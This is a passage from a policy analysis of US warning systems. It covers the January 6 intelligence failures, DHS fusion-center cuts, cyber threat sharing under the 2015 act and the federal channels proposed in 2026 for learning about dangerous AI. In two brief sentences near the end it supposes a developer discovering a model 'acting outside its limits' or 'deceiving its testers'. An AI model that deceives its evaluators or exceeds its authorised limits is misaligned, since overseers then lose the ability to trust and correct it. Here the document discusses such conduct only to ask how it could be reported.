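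In 2017 the House staff recommended that DHS send more intelligence officers to the centers. But in mid-2025 the department planned to cut about 750 of roughly 1,000 jobs at I&A, according to Lybrand's *DHS intelligence branch planning to shrink staffing by 75%* (CNN). DHS said it was removing redundant roles and "non-critical programs". Government Executive (2025) reported that DHS aimed to keep 275 people, around 80 of them at fusion centers.

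The people who received I&A's help protested the cuts. Bloomberg Government's *Noem Warned to Avoid Deep Intelligence Cuts by Law Enforcement* (2025) reported that four groups, including the National Fusion Center Association and the association of big-city police chiefs, had written to Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem. CBS News reported that sheriffs had told Congress I&A was a critical partner for many of the centers. In the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Letter to DHS Secretary Noem and DNI Gabbard* (2025), the senior Democrats on the homeland security and intelligence committees asked the administration to consult Congress first. Later that July, Nextgov/FCW reported that DHS had paused the cuts.

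These accounts do not make clear how many I&A officers were still at the centers in 2026. The plan would have left about one officer for each of the network's roughly 80 centers, so a single vacancy could leave a state without its DHS officer. It would also have left fewer than 200 people for all of I&A's other work, including checking reports in Washington, where drafts had waited for months in 2009 and 2010, when the office was much larger. The states would still own their centers and could keep them open, but they would have more trouble getting a report to a federal reader or finding out what happened to it.

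## Warnings before January 6 that did not change the response

By January 2021 the reformed system had been running for more than fifteen years, and the threat was unusually visible. Congress was due to meet on January 6 to certify Joe Biden's victory over President Donald Trump. Trump, who falsely claimed to have won, had called his supporters to Washington for that day, and some of them openly discussed violence on social media. Thousands of people then attacked the Capitol, assaulted at least 174 police officers and delayed the certification until that night.

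The Democratic majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2023) gave the fullest account of the warnings. They obtained many internal emails, although the agencies withheld some documents and witnesses. Lawfare's *A New Senate Report Undermines FBI Excuses About Jan. 6* points out that a bipartisan Senate report in 2021 had left open why the FBI warned people so little.

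### Who warned whom

These are some of the main warnings that organizations sent each other in the two weeks before January 6. Parler was a social network popular with Trump's supporters, and the Proud Boys were a far-right group with a record of street violence.

| When | From | To | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec. 21 | Washington, DC fusion center | I&A | Threats to Congress, and talk of bringing guns into the city |
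| Dec. 23 | Postal Inspection Service | FBI, Capitol Police and others | A "high potential" for people to incite unrest |
| Dec. 24 | Parler | FBI | A user who wanted to "start eliminating people" |
| Dec. 26 | FBI | Capitol Police | An anonymous tip that armed groups planned to outnumber the police, and that the Proud Boys planned to kill people |
| Dec. 28 | DC fusion center | FBI, DHS, Capitol Police and others | A Parler user planning an attack, who told others to bring body armor |
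| Dec. 29 | DC fusion center | FBI, Capitol Police and others | A neo-Nazi-linked channel urging people to march into the Capitol |
| Jan. 2 | Parler | FBI | A user who wrote that protesters might take the Capitol building |
| Jan. 5, 3:45 p.m. | DC fusion center | FBI, DHS, Capitol Police, Secret Service, DC police | A website collecting politicians' addresses and their routes to the Capitol |
| Jan. 5, 6:57 p.m. | FBI, New Orleans | DHS and other federal agencies | An armed group waiting in Northern Virginia to answer "calls for help" |
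| Jan. 5, 7:37 p.m. | FBI, Norfolk | Police on the FBI's Washington task force, Virginia's fusion center | Calls for "war" at the Capitol, with a map of its tunnels |

Donell Harvin, the director of the DC fusion center, was so worried that he contacted Mike Sena, president of the National Fusion Center Association, who invited 80 centers to a conference call on January 4. Harvin expected five to seven states to join, but about 300 people did. The DC center's work was far more useful than most of the reports that Senate investigators had read in 2012. But the center belonged to the city government and had no say in how the Capitol Police, who answer to Congress, defended the Capitol.

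The Norfolk report, the best-known warning, was specific but arrived too late to have much effect. It quoted a post saying that Congress needed to hear "glass breaking" and "doors being kicked in". Its first page included a request that recipients not act on it without first coordinating with the FBI. The FBI emailed it to the task force and described it aloud at an interagency command post. A Capitol Police officer on the task force received it, but it did not reach the department's chief, Steven Sund. DC police chief Robert Contee said that nobody monitored the email list around the clock. FBI director Christopher Wray did not learn of the report until days after the attack.

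Even if everyone had read it immediately, they would have had only about 17 hours before rioters broke through the police line. The FBI had known about the armed group described in the New Orleans report since about January 3. The FBI said it had sent that report to the Capitol Police's task force officer, but the officer told GAO that it never arrived.

### What the FBI did with its tips

A warning can fail because the people who have it do not pass it on, because its recipients discount it, or because nobody has both the duty and the power to act. The record on the FBI mainly supports the second explanation. On December 27 the Bureau created a tag, CERTUNREST, to group tips about the certification in its Guardian system, and it opened several dozen relevant entries before the attack. On January 3 its Washington office summarized threats to kill politicians and storm the Capitol, but concluded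 that it had "identified no credible or verified threat". The head of the office, Steven D'Antuono, forwarded the entire summary to the FBI's deputy director so that the deputy director would not get a "sanitized version", but headquarters still issued no warning about January 6.

The Senate committee's staff concluded that the FBI had dismissed each threat separately, without considering what the threats meant together. Suppose, for illustration, that the FBI had 50 independent threats, each with a 2 percent chance of being serious. Someone who dismissed them all would expect to be right 49 times, but the chance that at least one was serious would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. The actual threats were not independent, because people copy one another online, so the true figure would be lower, though it could still be far above 2 percent.

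Jennifer Moore, who ran intelligence at the FBI's Washington office, defended the decision not to write a formal assessment. She said that her staff had briefed other agencies by phone several times a week, that those agencies had seen much of the same material, and that a written summary of threats nobody could act on would have been "a useless product". Sund and Contee, whose agencies were on the calls, testified that nobody had described anything like what happened. Christopher Rodriguez, who led the DC agency that included the fusion center, said written assessments would have helped because a reader can see how a judgment changes and why. His argument is stronger because a written assessment would also have forced the FBI to reconcile dozens of alarming tips with its conclusion.

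According to Roll Call's *Watchdog report pans Capitol Police over Jan. 6 threat sharing* (2023), GAO found that the FBI had not followed its own policies for some referrals from social media platforms and so had failed to share critical information with everyone who needed it. The Senate staff found that Moore had confused the standard for investigating a tip with the lower standard for reporting it to other agencies. The FBI had also switched to a new social media monitoring service on January 1 without leaving time to train its staff.

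Parler volunteered its warnings to the government, which received them but did not change its response. An AI company that reports a danger could run into the same problem.

### I&A after Portland

I&A, the DHS intelligence office, mostly failed to pass on what it knew. On December 21, one of its specialists briefed a senior analyst on posts that the specialist considered a credible threat to national security. From December 29, collectors (the staff who gather intelligence) searched for threats. On January 2, after seeing people share a map of the Capitol, the collectors wrote to each other that it felt as if people were "actually going to try and hurt politicians".

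DHS OIG's *I&A Identified Threats prior to January 6, 2021* (2022), a review by the department's inspector general, found that I&A issued no intelligence report on these threats before the attack. The Intercept (2022) reported that one official submitted a report for approval on January 5, but that I&A did not release it until January 8. According to HSToday's account of the review, I&A's counterterrorism staff identified signs that the day might turn violent but used them only to brief the office's own leaders. HSToday also described how field staff considered sending out reports at least three times but never did, for reasons the inspector general could not establish. I&A did email some threat information to local partners in Washington, as Sands noted for CNN, but those emails reached fewer people than a normal report would have.

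I&A was cautious in its reporting partly because members of Congress and others had criticized it for spying on lawful activity during the summer 2020 protests in Portland, Oregon. It had gathered and distributed intelligence on American journalists there. The inspector general found that this scrutiny had made collectors "hesitant" to issue reports before January 6, according to CBS News. The Senate committee's staff called the change after Portland a "pendulum swing".

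The Portland criticism probably did contribute, but it is hard to say how much. Collectors gave this explanation after a disaster, when it partly excused them. I&A had also hired inexperienced collectors in the months before the attack and had not trained them properly. Many believed they could report only credible threats, although I&A's guidelines also covered posts that added to knowledge of a known threat or showed a risk of violence. Like the FBI agents who misunderstood the "wall" before 2001, they followed a stricter rule than the real one. Fear of criticism would have made that mistake tempting, but better training could have corrected it.

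The critics of I&A's conduct in Portland were also right, but after Portland the safest choice for a junior employee was to write nothing. Collectors needed clear examples of what they could report, because many posts fall between easy cases such as a journalist's work and people discussing how to hang politicians.

### The Capitol Police and the missing lead agency

The Capitol Police had the clearest duty to act, but their own assessments contradicted one another. A 12-page memo of January 3, quoted by Reason, said that violence "cannot be ruled out" and warned that protesters might target Congress itself instead of counterprotesters. Yet a daily report on January 4 rated the chance that the groups would break the law as low, and another on January 5 called a major disruption "highly improbable", according to *Lessons Learned from the January 6th Intelligence Failures*, a Just Security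 article by the intelligence scholar Erik Dahl.

Officials had reason to expect a milder event. Trump's supporters had held similar protests in November and December, and the violence had mostly been limited to the streets. The FBI's Washington office expected a smaller crowd on January 6 because, it wrote, "each time the numbers get smaller". Sund testified that none of the intelligence he received had predicted what occurred. He later called the attack a "colossal" intelligence failure by his own department, according to The Bulwark's *Why the January 6th Mob Wasn't Stopped in Time*. *Insurrection's Eve*, an investigation by the watchdog group POGO, found that a reorganization had also disrupted the department's intelligence division just before the attack, though the division's leaders have broadly denied mismanagement. The record therefore suggests that the warnings did not change the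 Capitol Police's response because some reports did not reach the chief and analysts discounted others.

No federal agency was clearly in charge of the whole response. Defense Department officials said the Justice Department was the lead, while Justice and FBI officials said nobody had named a lead agency. The Secretary of Homeland Security could have settled the question by designating the January 6 session of Congress a National Special Security Event, a status used for inaugurations. The Secret Service would then have led the security planning. Planning for such events usually starts months ahead, so a designation in the last week of December might have achieved much less than an early one. But federal law sets the session's date, so it was known well in advance.

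The lack of a designated lead agency explains the poor coordination better than it explains the weak defenses. The Capitol Police could prepare for a crowd at their own building without a designation from anyone. But Sund needed approval from the board that oversaw him to bring in the National Guard beforehand, and it was hard for him to make the case without a stronger intelligence assessment.

### Where the reviews disagree

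In May 2022 GAO counted 38 threat reports on the election from the ten federal agencies it reviewed, including 26 about events planned for January 6. Six agencies warned of fights between opposing groups, but only two identified Congress or the Capitol as a target. GAO credited the FBI with one of the 26 reports and DHS with two, whereas the Senate staff counted two from the FBI and none from I&A. The counts probably differ because GAO was counting reports that drew partly on public sources, and because I&A is only one part of DHS.

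GAO's *Capitol Attack* (2023) found that all ten agencies had identified possible violence and that two, the FBI and the Capitol Police, had identified credible threats. One of these threats concerned a plan to block the Capitol's tunnels. That finding is hard to reconcile with the FBI's statement at 10 a.m. on January 6 that there were "no credible threats at this time".

The last of these reviews, by the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG, 2024), was less critical of the FBI. It found that the Bureau had only a supporting role that day, had recognized the potential for violence and had taken "significant and appropriate steps", according to NBC Philadelphia. But the FBI never canvassed its field offices for intelligence from their informants, which the inspector general called a "basic step". *Inspector General Report Details FBI Shortcomings Surrounding Jan. 6* (Manes, 2024)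 reported that the FBI had wrongly told Congress it had done so. Moore had asked congressional investigators why not one source had come forward. Part of the answer is that the FBI did not canvass for their intelligence, although doing so might have turned up little.

The House select committee that investigated the attack also gave the agencies more credit, finding that they "did successfully detect the planning for potential violence" (quoted in Pearls and Irritations' *The dangerous omission in the Jan. 6 report*). That finding is true and doesn't contradict the Senate staff's criticism. The Atlantic Council's *Domestic Violent Extremism and the Intelligence Challenge* (2021) similarly concluded that intelligence collection had been robust, and blamed weak analysis and senior officials who issued no warning. Before the attempted bombing of a Detroit flight in 2009, analysts had also missed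 the links between reports they already held, but in the case of January 6 the target and date were public.

### Dahl's two conditions

Dahl, who spent 21 years as a naval intelligence officer, had argued in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) that broad warnings of danger rarely prevent attacks. He said prevention requires specific tactical warning, such as where and when an enemy will strike, and decision-makers who are ready to believe it. The US Navy had both before the Battle of Midway in 1942. Its codebreakers identified the Japanese target and the approximate date, and Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted them enough to set an ambush.

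Decision-makers before January 6 clearly failed Dahl's test of receptivity. In his article on the attack, he argued that alarming and reassuring reports had canceled each other out in leaders' minds, especially because nobody had written an overall assessment. He also thought leaders had expected far too much precision. Yogananda Pittman, the acting chief who replaced Sund, testified that no intelligence had identified a specific credible threat that thousands of people would attack the police to break in and stop the certification. Few intelligence officers could promise a prediction that exact.

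It is less clear whether the warnings were specific enough. They gave a date, a building and several of the methods that rioters later used, including overwhelming the police with numbers, but they did not establish how many people would follow through. Some appear to have been false alarms, such as one about a plan to fly an airplane into the Capitol, which Dahl listed in a timeline for Just Security. After Senate staff published their findings in 2023, he said he was surprised by the "sheer volume" of warnings.

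Harvin's testimony is an objection to Dahl's first condition. He agreed that few threats were specific and credible, but he thought the vast number of vaguer ones should have led the Capitol's defenders to prepare for the worst case. Police can put up fences and call in more officers without the specific threat they would need to arrest someone or search a house.

Rough figures support him. The Senate committee's staff put the damage from the attack at more than $2.7 billion. Suppose stronger defenses would have cost $10 million and prevented half of that damage. They would have been worth buying if the chance of such an attack was above about 0.7 percent (10 ÷ 1,350), even before counting deaths and injuries. Dahl could reply that Washington has many protests, and that officials who treat each one as a possible assault will soon stop taking warnings seriously. That is a good reason not to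 fortify the Capitol for every march, but few marches come with dozens of threats against a session of Congress on a known date.

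## Sharing cyber threat information with companies

Cybersecurity is a closer precedent for AI than terrorism is. Companies own most of the American computer networks that hackers attack, and their staff are often the first to notice an attack. In December 2020, the security company FireEye discovered that hackers had entered its network through an update to software from another company, SolarWinds. The same update had let the hackers into several federal agencies, which had not noticed. The government learned of the break-in because FireEye chose to report it.

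Many companies that suffer a cyber attack would rather keep quiet. Customers may sue over stolen data, a regulator may ask why the defenses were weak, and bad publicity drives away business. Lawyers have also worried that exchanging details of an attack with a competitor might break antitrust law. An AI developer that finds a user building a weapon with its model, or a model acting outside its limits, has similar reasons to keep quiet. One difference is that thousands of companies suffer cyber attacks, so one victim's report can protect many others, whereas only a few companies train the most capable AI models.

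### Centers run by industries

The government first encouraged companies to organize the exchange themselves. In May 1998, President Bill Clinton signed a directive calling for the owners of critical infrastructure, such as banks, power grids and telephone networks, to set up an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). Industries formed separate centers, beginning with financial firms in 1999, and the White House has since proposed one for AI.

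Members of an ISAC typically exchange the internet addresses that attackers use, samples of malicious software and fraudulent emails, details of newly discovered flaws, and advice on fixing them. The ISAC's analysts can remove the victim's name before they pass a report on. Two hospitals or two electric utilities often use the same equipment and attract the same attackers, so a report of an attack on one is likely to be useful to the other. ISACs can't force members to report anything, and in their early years they couldn't protect members from lawsuits.

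### What the 2015 act protects

Congress tried to remove the legal fears with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which President Obama signed in December 2015. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, runs the exchange that the act required. Both the act and the agency go by CISA.

The act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is information that describes or identifies part of an attack, such as a hacker's probing of a network, a security flaw, the way attackers control a computer they have broken into, or the harm they caused. A defensive measure, such as a firewall rule that blocks certain traffic, detects, prevents or reduces a threat. These definitions suit attacks that leave the same technical traces at many victims. An AI developer would find it harder to fit a model's strange behavior during a test into these categories.

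Sharing is voluntary, and the main incentive is protection from lawsuits. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2015) requires courts to promptly dismiss a case against a company for monitoring its systems, or for sharing or receiving an indicator, if the company followed the act's rules. One rule requires the company to remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. A company that sends an indicator to the government generally gets this protection only if it uses the DHS process.

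Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the other protections. Competitors can exchange indicators without antitrust liability, journalists and rivals cannot obtain them through freedom of information laws, and a company that shares them keeps its trade secret protection and legal privilege. Federal agencies may use what they receive for cybersecurity and a few other purposes, such as preventing a specific threat of death. Regulators may not use the information to take action against a company's lawful activities.

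The act still lets customers sue a company over the break-in itself if it protected their data badly, and they may learn of the attack in some other way. The act also does not require anyone to share an indicator, or to warn others or act after receiving one.

### From one company to the others

DHS opened the exchange, called Automated Indicator Sharing, in 2016. Participation is free. Suppose an electric utility finds that malicious software on an employee's laptop has been contacting a server abroad. The utility's security staff extract the server's internet address and the software's "hash", a short code computed from a file's contents that identifies the file. They leave out the employee's name, put the address and hash in a standard format that security software can read, mark how widely recipients may share them, and send them to the agency.

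The agency's software scans for personal information that the utility missed. If it flags an email address, for instance, an analyst checks whether the address is part of the attack and deletes it if it isn't. The agency also removes the utility's name, unless the utility has agreed to reveal it. The agency keeps a list of harmless sites so that it does not tell everyone to block them. It also adds a score based on whether other sources support the indicator.

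The system distributes indicators through three collections: one for every participant, one for federal agencies, and one for companies and other outside bodies that have signed a closer cooperation agreement. It sends indicators out almost immediately unless an analyst has to check something. A bank across the country can set its firewall to block the server without anyone there reading a report. Some companies that never joined also receive the indicator, through an ISAC or a security product they have bought.

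This arrangement protects the utility well, but it removes information that recipients might want. Other utilities would especially want to know that the victim was a utility. The agency also extracts indicators from classified reports, and the explanation of why an address is dangerous may stay classified. The 9/11 Commission had wanted agencies to separate facts from their sources in this way as long as the result was "still meaningful", but users of the feed complained that it often wasn't.

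### What the auditors found

The act required inspectors general to review the sharing every two years. These figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The last column includes defensive measures.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | no figure |
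| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 |

The number of indicators fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal source stopped sharing them. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* says that a key agency stopped over unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into the feed. According to the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, one federal partner had handed the work to another. The old partner shared about 9 million indicators in 2021, and the new one shared 16,697 in 2022. Sharing by everyone else fell only slightly, from about 0.9 million to 0.8 million.

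The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one participant. A cybersecurity platform joined in March and began passing on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89 percent of the public collection and 83 percent of the federal one, or about 4.4 million indicators in each. These were probably the same indicators, so the yearly total, which adds the collections together, seems to count them twice. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million.

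The loss of participants is harder to blame on one organization. The inspector general found that the agency had no strategy for recruiting and keeping them. The agency stopped promoting the feed in May 2022 without explanation, and one major organization learned of the feed only through its own research. But the pause came too late to explain most of the decline, since participation had already halved in 2021.

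Users of the feed were not very satisfied, even as it grew. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) covers 2019 and 2020, when the reported number of indicators more than doubled. The auditors could not verify the totals because the agency's staff had no direct access to the databases and the system could not count distinct indicators. The eight participants the auditors interviewed generally said the information was not consistently useful. Most indicators had too little context for anyone to decide what to do.

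The intelligence community's inspector general had also found that users often could not tell why an indicator was bad or whether it was still relevant. Attackers move between servers, so an address that was dangerous last month may now belong to a harmless business. Some participants received alerts about legitimate sites. Federal agencies could filter out some doubtful indicators, but smaller organizations did not always have the expertise. Many also lacked the staff to contribute. They could email a report about an attack but could not easily convert it into the format the feed required.

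The agency upgraded the system in March 2022, adding fields for context and the reliability score. For the 2025 review, auditors asked 135 participants for their views. Only 10 replied, all from the private sector, and they found the feed useful. Organizations that had lost interest were probably the least likely to reply. Agency officials said that users had less trouble with the number of indicators than with finding the ones relevant to their industry. An ISAC is better at selecting relevant indicators because its members all belong to one industry.

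The SANS Institute argued that the 2024 audit judged the feed largely by its volume and did not examine whether it prevented attacks. It also noted that the agency warns companies in other ways, including public advisories and a list of software flaws that hackers are known to be exploiting. Both criticisms are fair. Senate investigators had a similar difficulty when they counted fusion center reports. The feed costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each direct participant in 2024. That would be cheap if the feed had stopped even one large attack, but the auditors did not establish whether it had.

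The agency did evaluate one kind of sharing. It gave 2,315 classified indicators to a small group of infrastructure companies in 2023, but shared none in 2024 because it had decided that the results did not justify the extra technology and staff. Almost 2,000 people in the private sector held security clearances under DHS programs in 2024, so the sharing apparently did not stop for lack of people cleared to read the indicators.

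### A center for cyber intelligence

An internet address rarely reveals who is behind an attack or what they want. Intelligence agencies sometimes know, but their knowledge may be scattered among them. After hackers whom the government linked to North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in late 2014, White House officials said that no single body was responsible for producing a coordinated assessment of cyber threats. In February 2015 President Obama told the Director of National Intelligence to create such a body, the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center.

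The new center would not collect intelligence, investigate crimes or respond to attacks. Its analysts would combine the agencies' reporting for senior officials and support the government's other cyber centers. It was also supposed to get threat information declassified, or classified at a lower level, so that more people could use it. Critics objected that DHS, the FBI and the NSA already had cyber centers, and that another would add bureaucracy. The 9/11 Commission had made a related complaint about the NCTC's predecessor.

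Outsiders can't easily tell which side was right, because the center wrote mostly for officials and its work left far less public evidence than the feed did. Current and former officials told Defense One (2025) that the center was critical for sharing cyber information within the American government and with other governments. They knew its work best, but some may have wanted to defend an institution they had helped to run.

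In August 2025 ODNI gave redundancy, the objection raised in 2015, as its reason for dismantling the center. It said that parts of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence community's broad assessments, already monitored cyber threats and that many other bodies coordinated cyber work. ODNI expected the change to save $10 million a year. According to 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*, the center's functions would move to the council and another part of ODNI.

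The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, warned that the plan could return cyber intelligence to "pre-9/11 dysfunction". That seems too strong, since the agencies' own cyber centers and the ISACs remained. But ODNI's argument overlooks the risk that several offices can watch the same threat without any of them being responsible for combining the information, as happened with the CIA and the NCTC before the attempted bombing on Christmas Day 2009. Moving the center's work could succeed if someone at the council clearly has that responsibility.

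### Protection outside the feed

Supporters of the 2015 act argue that the feed is a small part of the cooperation the law makes possible. Companies also warn one another directly, exchange reports through ISACs and work with federal agencies during an attack. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), another law firm's account, says that organizations shared more over the act's first decade and often relied on its protections, because they no longer feared crippling lawsuits.

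Its main example is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that broke into American telecommunications networks. The FBI praised the companies' cooperation, which helped contain the hackers and let officials share information with 80 other countries. This is better evidence for cooperation than for the act, because the companies needed help with a serious break-in and might have worked with the FBI anyway. Still, a company's lawyers may have to approve a disclosure within hours, and clear legal protection plausibly makes them quicker to agree.

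Congress had limited the act to ten years, and it lapsed for about six weeks after September 30, 2025, when the government shut down. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reported that the lapse seemed to have had little effect on sharing. This is some evidence against claims that companies would stop sharing without the act. But companies had good reason to expect a renewal, and Congress later restored the protections retroactively, so a permanent expiry could have a much larger effect.

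Congress has since renewed the act three times, never for as long as a year from the date of signing:

- On November 12, 2025, it extended the act to January 30, 2026.
- After another brief lapse, President Trump signed an extension on February 3 that ran to September 30, 2026.
- A stopgap funding law then extended the act to December 11, 2026.

Short renewals of the cyber information-sharing law pass easily as part of larger bills. The Senate approved its version of the latest one, a stopgap funding bill, by 90 votes to 6, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs*. A long renewal also has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has held it up because he wants it to address his free speech concerns, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through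 December* (2026).

Supporters have therefore tried to attach a long renewal to the annual defense policy bill. The House version would extend the act to 2035 and add a definition of AI. On November 1, 2026, 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But a Senate vote to begin debate on its own version had failed 50 to 46 in July, in a dispute over military action against Iran and spending levels. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. As of mid-November, the act was still due to expire on December 11.

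Another lapse would affect work on AI directly. The Treasury Department has started a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, partly because AI is making software flaws easier to exploit. Companies and federal agencies use it to find and fix these flaws together. Industry associations told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally at risk" without the act's protections.

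## What the United States has built and proposed for AI warning

By December 2026 the American government had several channels for learning about dangerous AI from the companies that develop it. Almost all depended on the companies' consent, and most dealt with cyber attacks. The table shows the main ones, including two that were still plans at the dates given.

| Channel | Who sends what to whom | Voluntary? | Classified information? |
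|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Developers give Commerce Department testers access to new models, and the testers send back findings | Yes | Generally no |
| AI-ISAC (planned, February 2026) | Companies and agencies would send each other threat intelligence, software flaws and incident reports | Probably, like other ISACs | Undecided |
| Tests under Executive Order 14409 | Developers give federal agencies early access to models, and the agencies may share their assessments | Yes | Yes |
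| Gold Eagle | Companies report software flaws to a clearinghouse run by the Treasury, which helps to distribute fixes | Yes | Not specified |
| Partnerships under the June 5 memorandum | Defense and intelligence agencies give companies threat intelligence and security help | Yes | Possible, on terms not yet set |
| Incident reporting to the Super Intelligence Force (in design, November 2026) | Developers would tell the government about breaches and other failures | Undecided | Undecided |

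### Tests around release

The oldest channel runs through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI institute in the Commerce Department. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, test major new models before and after their release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not cover every developer of the most capable models and did not provide for publishing the results.

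Access to the model lets officials check a company's claims for themselves. But a test around the time of release cannot show what a user will do with the model months later, or what an unreleased model is doing on the company's own network. CAISI also has no power to make a company take part or to stop a release.

The White House proposed a broader exchange in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would lead an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC, modeled on the centers that banks and electric utilities use. Six months later, the proposal had reached the stage of a "pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Nick Andersen, a senior official at the DHS cybersecurity agency, did not know when the center would open. He said officials were trying not to duplicate what companies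 already did among themselves, and were still working out how government and industry should share leadership.

Members of an AI-ISAC would have less in common than members of the older centers, who face the same attackers. A few developers would have most of the evidence about models, and a great many other members would be companies that use AI or are attacked by hackers using it. Reporting would also be harder for a developer whose model misbehaves than for a hospital seeking help after an attack, because the developer would be telling its customers and competitors about a defect in its product.

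### Classified tests and a clearinghouse for flaws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyber attacks. The process has four main steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
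2. Agencies assess the model's cyber abilities with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it passes the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that the operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defenses first.

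Keeping the tests classified makes it harder for developers to train models to do well on them and hides which kinds of attack worry the NSA. But a developer may learn that its model is dangerous without learning enough to fix it. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the agencies that hold the classified information decide how much to share.

The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service identified other possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing, but lawyers at Ropes & Gray (2026) thought that its voluntary arrangements "could harden into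 de facto compliance expectations". Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government still made Anthropic suspend a model.

The order also created the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced its launch on July 14. *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times that month, almost certainly describes the same body. The group brings together AI developers and the companies that run essential services, such as hospitals and energy networks, to share information about software flaws that AI has found.

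If a developer's model finds a flaw in a program that hundreds of water utilities use, the clearinghouse should, under the order, check that the flaw is real, decide how urgent it is, and help get a patch to the utilities before hackers find the flaw. It is also supposed to stop companies from scanning the same code separately. This matters because AI has made flaws much easier to find, while the people who maintain the software, many of them volunteers, still have to read each report. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the White House worked with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute on a platform for receiving outside reports. Officials planned to search for flaws with advanced commercial models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

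The White House said that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws in July. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) pointed out that the announcement left out most of what a participant would want to know, including who the other participants were, whether software makers had promised to write patches and operators to install them, and how long participants would keep a flaw secret. Deciding how long to keep a flaw secret is hard because each additional person who knows about it before it is patched may leak it, but operators who don't know about it remain exposed. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

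Gold Eagle suits dangers that a software patch can fix. Like the older DHS feed of cyber threat indicators, it handles technical facts that every recipient interprets the same way. A developer that caught a user designing a toxin, or caught a model deceiving its testers, would have no software flaw to report.

### The memorandum of June 5

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the secretaries of defense and energy, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) and the head of the NSA 120 days, or until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships could include sharing threat intelligence, testing models together, helping to vet employees and protecting data centers.

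These partnerships are mainly meant to help companies protect their technology from foreign theft, including distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Companies could easily use them to warn the government as well, but the memorandum does not require this. Under a separate paragraph, the DNI must make foreign AI a priority for intelligence collection. The government may therefore learn a good deal about Chinese models through espionage while relying on companies to volunteer information about American ones.

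The memorandum also gives some companies a reason to be wary. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, one of which is that no supplier may be able to switch off an AI system that the armed forces rely on. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include sharing threat intelligence. The drafters evidently foresaw that the government might need warnings from a company it had fallen out with. Such a company might well wonder how officials would use what it told them.

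### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, a few days after executives of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force with Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members too.

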